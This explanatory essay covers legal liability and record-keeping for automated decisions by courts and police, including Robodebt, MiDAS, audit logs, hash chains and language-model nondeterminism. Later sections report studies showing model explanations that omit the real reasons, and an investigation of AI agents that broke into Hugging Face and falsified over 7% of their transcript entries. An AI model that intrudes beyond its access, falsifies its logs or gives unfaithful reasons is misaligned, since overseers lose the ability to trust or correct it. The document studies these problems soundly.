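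The law is less clear if no judge takes part. The Supreme Court grants judicial immunity according to the work someone does, whatever their title. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), it refused immunity to a judge who fired a probation officer, because managing staff is administrative work. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), it refused immunity to a court reporter who failed to deliver a transcript, because her job did not involve the kind of judgement the immunity protects. An official who buys a machine judge is also doing administrative work, so a wrongly convicted American might do better to sue that official. The vendor could still argue that its software does a judge's work and deserves a judge's immunity.

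In England, the Human Rights Act 1998 allows damages for judicial acts done in good faith in very few cases, mainly unlawful detention, and it counts acts done on a judge's behalf as judicial. The court only fined the cyclist, so she could expect her money back but probably no compensation under that Act.

### Suing the police

Americans who sue the police for violating their constitutional rights usually rely on section 1983, a federal law from 1871. It applies to "every person" who uses state authority to deprive someone of a federal right or causes this to happen. The claimant has to identify such a person, prove the violation and show that this person caused it.

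Suppose a police robot in an American city mistakes a cyclist for a wanted woman and blocks her way for half an hour, with no human involved. The robot is almost certainly not a "person" who can be sued under Section 1983, the federal civil rights statute. Neither is a state, as the Supreme Court held in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989), so she could not use the statute to get damages from a state police force. She could still sue individual officers and the city.

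An officer is liable only for his own conduct. The one who switched the robot on that morning never decided to stop her, and his boss is not liable merely for being the boss. Even if she showed that one of them had violated her rights, he would have qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. Courts usually look for cases with similar facts, and robots that stop people are too new for there to be any. Precedent could take a long time to develop. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), judges have been free to dismiss a claim because the law was unclear without saying what the law is, which leaves the next claimant with no precedent either.

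Cities do not have qualified immunity. But under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is not liable just because one of its employees violated someone's rights. The claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. If an officer beats a suspect against orders, for example, the city can say that he broke its rules.

A city can less easily blame a rogue employee for what a machine does. If the police chief sets the robot to stop people on very weak matches, and a weak match is too little for reasonable suspicion, the unlawful stops result from his policy rather than an employee's misconduct. *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986) held that even one decision by an official with final authority can count as policy. The cyclist would still have to find out who chose the setting.

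An error that nobody chose is much harder to bring under *Monell*. If the settings were sensible and the robot misread a face, she would have to show that the city had been deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk, not just careless. In *Board of County Commissioners of Bryan County v. Brown* (1997), an Oklahoma sheriff had hired a relative as a deputy without properly checking his criminal record, which included assault. The deputy injured a woman while pulling her from a truck. The Supreme Court found the county not liable because the woman had not shown that such an injury was a plainly obvious consequence of hiring him. A city that buys a badly tested robot is in much the same position.

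So when a machine acts alone, the cyclist may have no section 1983 claim against an officer or the city, because no officer violated the cyclist's rights and the city had no policy of violating them. The case against the city gets stronger as errors accumulate. A city that left the robot running after 50 recorded false stops would find it hard to claim ignorance. But the first victims might still get nothing under section 1983, and later ones would need someone to have kept count of the errors. Victims could also sue for negligence under state law, though many states restrict such claims against public bodies.

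British law offers a more direct claim against the police. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a person can get compensation, including for distress, from an organisation that broke the data rules, unless the organisation proves that it was in no way responsible. If the police broke the rules on solely automated decisions by acting on the face match, the cyclist would not need to identify an officer who was at fault. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive also provides for compensation from the authority.

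### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS accuse people of fraud and find them guilty. The system looked for discrepancies in their records and sent them questionnaires, often to online accounts they no longer checked. It could treat a failure to reply in time as grounds for a fraud finding. The state then seized pay, tax refunds and other assets, as the Michigan Attorney General (2022) acknowledged.

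Michigan admitted that 93% of the fraud findings that no human had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Of all the fraud findings from the period, about 50,000, the state had by then confirmed that more than 20,000 were false, and it was still checking others.

*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in 2015, was a class action against the agency in Michigan's own courts. States have broad immunity from damages, so the claimants relied on the right to due process in the state's constitution. It took them seven years to establish that they could get money for violations of that right. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the state's Supreme Court ruled for them in summer 2022. The state settled that October for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

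The settlement covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The agency had initially estimated that more than 40,000 were affected (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024), so only about one in 13 received a share. Michigan requires people who sue the state to give notice quickly, which excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken more than six months before the suit. The judge congratulated the lawyers on getting "100 percent settlement or better" for the people they could represent. An earlier settlement had offered a much larger group reversals of false findings and, in many cases, refunds, though a refund does not compensate someone for losing her flat while the state had her money.

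In the other case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*, a few claimants sued two vendors, FAST and CSG, and five officials in federal court, but not the state (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, 2021). Private companies can be liable under section 1983 when they act jointly with the state. The federal appeals court at first allowed the due process claims against the officials to proceed, but in 2023 it held that the officials had qualified immunity.

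Four claimants then settled for $180,000. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, both companies said they would have won at trial, and FAST said the claimants had conceded it was not responsible. Because the case settled, there was no verdict on whether the companies were right.

In *Bauserman*, taxpayers paid, through money the legislature had set aside. The state gave a partial explanation, acknowledging that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, as Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports. Neither lawsuit made an official pay damages, and a civil suit could not have disciplined anyone. Michigan compensated some victims fully without a court ever ruling on which individuals were at fault.

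### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, wrongly spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and truthfully report no income while claiming benefits. The software would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. It would then flag her for hiding earnings. The government would demand the money back unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

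The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It kept using income averaging even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method and the government's own lawyers had advised that it was unlawful.

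The Robodebt software behaved predictably, dividing by 26 as people had programmed it to. Officials knew, or could easily have found out, what the system would do, so Matthias's learning rover is a poor model for this case.

In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, published its findings after hearing 115 witnesses. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). It found that the calculation did not follow the method in social security law and was often inaccurate, and that the demands made recipients and their families suffer. It also found that the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the averaging or the legal objections to it.

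#### Who paid

The Australian government paid with taxpayers' money. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, and not to pursue certain invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The payment was for interest on money the government had wrongly taken, which it also had to refund.

The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. A claimant must prove that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. The lawyers appealed against their own settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the new settlement in June 2026. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of a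 victim's death. The settlement ended the case before a trial could decide whether anyone had committed misfeasance.

The first robodebt settlement payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, but they will still receive far more than they would have without the inquiry. An inquiry that forces officials to explain themselves can give victims the evidence they need to sue.

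#### Who explained

The Royal Commission made officials explain themselves in public, but an earlier attempt to hold them to account had failed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it ran for another two and a half years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the social services department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. An accountability forum that relies on the officials it is questioning for its facts can end up protecting them.

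#### Who was punished

The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, as its statute defines the term. The two were Wilson and Mark Withnell, a manager in the human services department who had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. The body cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister at the time and later became prime minister.

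The anti-corruption body didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, saying there was not enough admissible evidence. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors also could not have used key admissions made during the investigation. An inquiry that compels people to talk may therefore learn what happened but be unable to give prosecutors evidence they can use. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports that both officials had already retired.

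A separate inquiry examined whether 16 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. It found 97 breaches by 12 of them, according to ACOSS, an Australian welfare organisation. Two former agency heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of these breaches, but the commissioner could not sanction them because they had left the public service. SBS, a public broadcaster, reported that four people still in the public service received sanctions such as fines, demotions and reprimands. These four were not moral crumple zones in Elish's sense, since the inquiry had found that they broke the rules themselves.

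### Suing the vendor

A company that sells a face matcher to the police has no contract with the cyclist. She could sue it for negligence, but she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care and fell short of what a careful developer would have done. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as a fine.

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays if its product was defective and the defect caused harm, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the software, for instance through updates.

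The directive also lets a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant material, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

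This would help the cyclist if a police robot ran into her and broke her wrist, but probably not if she were falsely convicted. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A fine is a purely financial loss, which does not count on its own, and nor does discrimination or a violation of privacy. She might have a claim if the accusation led to diagnosed depression, but she would have to link the illness to a defect in the product's safety.

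The company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances. It covers the kind of error for which Matthias's argument is strongest, one that no reasonable test would have revealed. Where the defence is available, the victim bears the loss.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have better suited someone who was wrongly fined but not injured. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law compensates. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. Such claimants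 in Europe therefore depend on data protection law and on national rules, which vary.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. Claims against AI developers can end before a court reaches this question. After court officials referred a lawyer for discipline over AI-generated errors in a brief, the lawyer sued the officials and OpenAI. According to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney’s AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026), a judge held in July 2026 that the officials had judicial immunity and declined to take up the state-law product liability claims.

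American companies that sell to government may have another defence. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a co-pilot who drowned after his Marine helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for such a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only it knew about.

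The defence exists so that the government can choose a design without paying for the contractor's liability through higher prices. Courts disagree about how far it extends beyond military equipment. A vendor would find it difficult to use for a face matcher that a city bought off the shelf, since the city approved no detailed design. A vendor that built a system to a federal agency's precise instructions would have a better chance, particularly if the agency had insisted on the setting that caused the false matches. The cyclist's American counterpart could then lose a claim against the vendor because the government chose the design, and qualified immunity could defeat a claim against the official who chose it.

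### Suing the machine

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" who would have to make good the damage they caused. The EU never adopted this, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

A legal person is anything that can have rights and duties in law, and companies qualify although they have no minds. If the court's software were a legal person with its own insurance or compensation fund, the cyclist could sue it without first working out whether the manufacturer, the police or the ministry had caused the error. Similarly, maritime law has long allowed a person with a claim to sue a ship itself, and the court can sell the ship to pay the claim even if the owner is abroad.

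Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant oppose legal personhood for machines in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They accept that legislators could grant it, but warn that humans would use it to avoid liability. A vendor could assign a risky system to an "electronic person" that owned almost nothing. Victims who sued would win a judgment against a defendant that couldn't pay, and the vendor would argue that it wasn't liable because the machine was a separate legal person.

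Something similar happened with another artificial legal person, the International Tin Council, through which governments supported the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, but the English courts held that only the council was liable for the debts.

Supporters could answer that the law should require every electronic person to have enough insurance. That would meet much of the objection about money, although developers would have less reason to be careful unless their own premiums rose with each error. But the protection would come from the insurance, which doesn't require personhood. Cars are still property under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, but if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was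 responsible. A legislature could likewise make the state pay a fixed sum for every automated conviction that a court overturns, without proof of fault. The cyclist would then know to claim from the state, which has plenty of money.

A fund of either kind would need to leave other investigations open. If the 433,000 Australians had been able to claim only from Robodebt itself, as a legal person, it might have paid them all promptly, and nobody would have needed to ask what officials had told the Ombudsman.

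## What must be recorded so that a human can reconstruct the decision?

The cyclist's conviction would be harder to reconstruct than Robodebt's sums, which any investigator could redo with a calculator. An examiner would have to find out what the street machine's camera captured, how the matcher used that to arrive at a name, and what the later systems did with the name. She can do this only if someone arranged to keep the right records before anything went wrong.

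| What the audit log should hold | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, such as the full video | Was the light red, and does the rider look like this woman? |
| Version and settings of each system | Was this the software that passed the tests, and would a stricter threshold have cleared her? |
| Instructions, such as the standing orders for a language model | Did someone tell the system to treat a match as proof? |
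| Inputs, such as the reference photo and the case file | Was the photo really hers, and did her employer's letter reach the court's system? |
| Intermediate steps, such as the scores of other people | Did someone else match almost as well? |
| Output, word for word | What did the system decide that day, as opposed to what it would produce now? |
| Time of each event | Could she have been at the junction, and did the fine go out before her reply came in? |
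| Every human action, including changes to settings | Did anyone look at her case, for how long, and who chose the threshold? |

The log must include the intermediate steps, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the police set the threshold at 70, and the matcher gave the cyclist a score of 71 and a stranger 70.5. If the log holds only the output, it names the cyclist but not the stranger, so someone reviewing it has no reason to ask where the stranger was that evening.

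The recorded times must come from a reliable clock. If the cyclist left her desk at 6 p.m. and the machine logged the rider at 6.04, she has no alibi. But if the machine's clock was ten minutes fast, the rider crossed while she was still at work.

The log needs to identify the exact version of the software, not just the product name, because cloud providers may change the model behind a name without telling anyone (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). Someone also has to keep a working copy of that version so that the examiner can test it.

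### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, equivalent to the flight recorders used to investigate plane crashes. It would continuously record what the robot's sensors detect, what its motors do and what state its software is in, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). It would also record the robot's high-level decisions and, if the robot takes spoken commands, ideally both the raw sound and the speech recogniser's text.

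Keeping both the audio and the transcript could matter a great deal to the cyclist. Suppose she tells the street machine "I wasn't riding" and the recogniser turns this into "I was riding". An examiner with only the transcript would think she had confessed. The audio would show that she denied it, but the examiner would also need the transcript to see why the machine ignored her denial.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that a box recording each step of a robot's ethical reasoning could let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot with a separate module that applies explicit rules, but much less so for a neural network, because the box could store the network's internal state perfectly and still nobody could interpret it.

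*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for the black box, which can be a device or software. The box is meant to help investigate near misses as well as accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the idea in a staged accident. Volunteers acted out the accident, one of them wearing a powered upper-body exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and compared their accounts with the robot's data to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it next time.

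The exercise shows how an investigation can combine testimony with a log. It is less useful as a guide to criminal cases, where the police may own the recorder and have a reason to hide what is on it.

Keeping the raw video of a junction also conflicts with privacy, because it shows everyone who passed. The police could overwrite the video after a few days unless the machine had accused someone. An examiner could then check the accusations, but could not look for offenders the machine had missed or find out whether it had missed some kinds of people more than others.

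### How to detect a changed entry

A log is of little use if its owner can quietly rewrite it. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short number called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and even a tiny change almost always gives a different one. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it:

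*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the latest entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash, and *H* is the hash function.

A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 1. The first entry is the time, 6.04 p.m., written as 604, so the first hash is 7 × 1 + 604 = 611. The table continues the chain and shows what happens if someone later changes the match score from 71 to 91 to make the case look stronger.

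| Entry | Original | Hash | After the change | Hash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time | 604 | 611 | 604 | 611 |
| Match score | 71 | 348 | 91 | 368 |
| Threshold | 70 | 506 | 70 | 646 |
| Fine in pounds | 50 | 592 | 50 | 572 |

The forger changed one entry, but every hash from that point on is different. Because this hash function is so simple, he could hide the change by also altering the threshold to 930, which would bring the third hash back to 506. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry that gives the same hash.

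But if the forger controls the whole log, he can more easily recalculate all the later hashes, producing a consistent chain that ends in 572. Only someone who already knows that it should end in 592 can catch him. The police therefore have to give the latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as a court or a regulator. The outsider learns nothing about the case from the number 592, but can use it later to check the log.

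A log entry is unprotected until the next hash is deposited. If the police deposit a hash every midnight, they have almost six hours to alter the entry from 6.04 p.m.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. If an officer changes the threshold through a program that keeps no records, the chain remains intact. The chain cannot correct a false reading from a dirty lens or a fast clock either, because it protects false entries just as well as true ones. How much weight a court should give a log is therefore a separate question from whether anyone altered it.

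### Proving that everyone got the same rule

The police may not want to publish their matching rule, since offenders could learn how to avoid it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes using two cryptographic tools to show that an authority used one fixed rule for everyone, without revealing the rule.

A *commitment* lets the police fix a rule without revealing it. They combine the rule with a long random number, calculate the hash and publish it. They cannot change the rule afterwards without changing the hash, and nobody can work out the rule from the hash. Without the random number, anyone could discover a threshold between 0 and 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities and seeing which one matched.

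A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different without revealing which is red. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

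In the cyclist's case, the police would first publish a commitment to their rule. They would then commit to the data they used about her and give her a proof that the rule, applied to that data, produces her match. She could check the proof against the published commitment. If a judge later ordered the police to reveal the rule, anyone could confirm that it was the one they had committed to. The same tools can make secret surveillance accountable. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to surveillance orders and prove that they have followed the rules, without alerting the suspects.

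This would catch an official who used a lower threshold for people he disliked, but it would not show that the rule was just. Robodebt would have passed the test, since it applied the same unlawful formula to everyone. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. A face matcher might treat every image the same way, with a valid proof each time, and still misidentify some groups more often.

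Secrecy is also harder to defend at a trial than during an investigation. The cyclist wants to argue that a score of 71 is too weak to justify convicting anyone, and a proof that the police followed their rule does not help her argue this if she cannot see the rule.

### Running the decision again

If the log contains the inputs, the settings and the exact version, an examiner can run the system again and compare the results. With ordinary software, a different result means that the log is wrong or incomplete, but a language model may give a different result even when the log is accurate and complete.

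A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and usually chooses each one partly at random from the likely candidates. Operators can make the model always take the most likely candidate by setting the "temperature" to zero, but the same question can still get different answers.

One reason is rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a model does an enormous number of such additions, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks. The rest of the text may then differ too.

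*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the explanation that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave in 2025 for why the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which it adds the numbers. In a machine court, the verdict on the cyclist could in principle depend on how many other cases the server was handling at that moment.

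*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measured such effects by running the same tests under 12 different set-ups. According to the summary in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the models' answers and accuracy changed with batch size, the number and type of chips, and the precision of the arithmetic, even with random choice switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, which sells AI tools for editing code, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. With software that makes the result independent of the batch, all 1,000 outputs matched. This took about 34% more computing, which a court could surely accept.

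Where a court has not done this, the examiner should run the case many times. If 990 of 1,000 runs convict the cyclist, the verdict was stable, but it could still be wrong, because a false match would affect every run. If only 550 do, chance played a large part in the conviction, which is a good reason to overturn it whatever the log contains.

Running the model again cannot replace a saved copy of its original explanation, because the explanation may also change from run to run, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. If the court did not save the reasons it gave the cyclist, a new run may produce reasons that had nothing to do with her conviction.

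### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a model's original reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They usually test this by changing something in the question and, if the answer changes, checking whether the written reasoning mentions what was changed.

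Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen this answer before. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer. An AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. When the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in only 35.5% of cases.

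These percentages depend on the method. A different classifier gave 82.6% for the same cases. A 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues had found much lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps partly because his hints were more explicit.

A more useful result for record-keeping is that the models mentioned the hint more often in their working notes than in their final answers. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the notes mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the answers did. One model mentioned it in 93% of its notes and in none of its answers. Some of this difference may be due to brevity, since the models only had to choose an option. But a court that published the machine's judgment and deleted its notes would discard the more informative text.

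A model's explanation sometimes omits a factor that changed its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications, changing one detail at a time. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When changing the religion reversed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated the same level of debt as decisive against one version of the applicant and acceptable for the other. Either explanation would look sensible on its own, so nobody could discover the pattern by reading one applicant's file.

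Legal citations are no more reliable. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave models the facts of 30 human rights cases and asked whether they showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then of Article 3, which bans torture. The models almost always cited the article they were asked about, but they changed their verdict when the article changed in only 31% to 59% of cases.

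That range overstates the problem, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. A fairer test uses only cases in which the correct answers differ. A set of confidentiality agreements had 12 such cases for each model, and the models changed their answer in 50% to 67% of them, though they should have done so in all of them. Some of the failures may have been ordinary legal mistakes, the samples were small, and the models were not the strongest available. Still, when Sadhu and colleagues reworded a question without changing its meaning, 14% to 23% of the verdicts in the human rights cases changed, which would be alarming in a court.

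The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, with other models as the observers. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. For example, an observer who made 20 errors in 100 cases without the explanations might make 13 with them. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for it.

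However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

A machine's written judgment is useful evidence of how the machine decides, but an examiner should test it before believing it. She could remove the face match from the cyclist's file, change the cyclist's name, or make the employer's letter more or less convincing, and see whether the system still convicts. If the stated reason for convicting was that the letter was unpersuasive, but a much stronger letter makes no difference, that was probably not the real reason. The examiner needs the complete file and a working copy of the system to run these tests.

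A correct reason for a refusal can still be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. A model correctly tells them that their savings are over the limit. They reduce their savings, apply again, and are refused because they own a home, which had already made them ineligible when they first applied. Among 17,859 explanations that fully stated one correct reason for a refusal with several possible grounds, 37% would have left the applicant in this position. The log should therefore list every rule that counted against a person, not just the one in the refusal letter.

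### Six months of logs

From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems for courts and police to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as the street machine's face matcher, the records must include at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

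This list would help the cyclist, but it does not expressly include the match score, the threshold or the other candidates. Article 12 sets no minimum list for software that helps judges.

Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. But Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. An examiner could therefore still have the system's design documents long after the record of what it did to the cyclist had been deleted.

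Six months is longer than most deadlines for an appeal. Under English law, which is not subject to the Act, a person convicted by magistrates normally has 15 working days to appeal to the Crown Court, and a claim for judicial review must be made promptly and within three months.

The six months run from the event, not from the conviction. An English prosecutor generally has six months from a minor offence to bring the charge, so the log of the face match could be deleted in the same week that the cyclist first heard of it. Even an ordinary case could take about six months, since the median of more than 160 days that Fair Trials cited, plus three weeks for an appeal, comes to at least 181 days.

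Other remedies take much longer. An automatic online conviction can be set aside at any time, and people in England usually have six years to bring a negligence claim. The Robodebt inquiry reported eight years after the scheme began. A court that uses a machine should therefore keep the log for more than six months, at least until the last ordinary deadline has passed, and for longer if anyone still disputes the case.

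### What outside investigators had to work with

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) reconstructs what a large number of AI agents did while OpenAI was testing them. The agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

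They had far more material than the cyclist could expect to get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents exchanged messages. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of computing for their analysis.

The investigators could not run the main model, so they could not repeat its decisions or test its stated reasons with altered inputs. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's work but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those. Most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, and more than 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious,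 but they could not rule out subtler ones. A machine that can write to its own log can corrupt it, so a separate system should keep the record.

How the evidence was selected also mattered. OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators obtained a much broader set for their last visit. To check whether it was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

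An examiner of the machine court could do the same by taking 100 fines from the bank's records and looking for the log of each conviction. A fine with no matching entry would reveal an event that the court never logged, which a hash chain cannot detect.

The investigation did not cover some questions, including how training had produced the agents' behaviour. METR wants future investigators to try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those investigators would need records of the training as well as of the incident.

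Many transcripts also ran to millions of words or parts of words, so the investigators used AI agents to read them. The agents produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. A person could read the cyclist's file in an afternoon, but an inquiry into 50,000 convictions would probably need a machine to read the logs, and people would have to check its work against a sample they had read themselves.

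## How far should a court trust a machine's record?

Between 2000 and 2015, British courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, because an accounting program called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Often no money was missing, and a software fault had created the apparent shortfall. Many of the subpostmasters went to prison for theft or false accounting.

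Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports over 900 prosecutions, which probably include cases other prosecutors brought. The Post Office prosecuted most of the cases itself, so the prosecutor also controlled the evidence about whether its computer worked.

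### The presumption that the computer was right

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer printout into an English criminal trial only if the prosecution first showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. The prosecution also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault could not have affected the printout's contents.

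Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, on the advice of the Law Commission. That left a presumption that a computer worked properly unless there is evidence that it did not. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on it must then prove that it worked properly.

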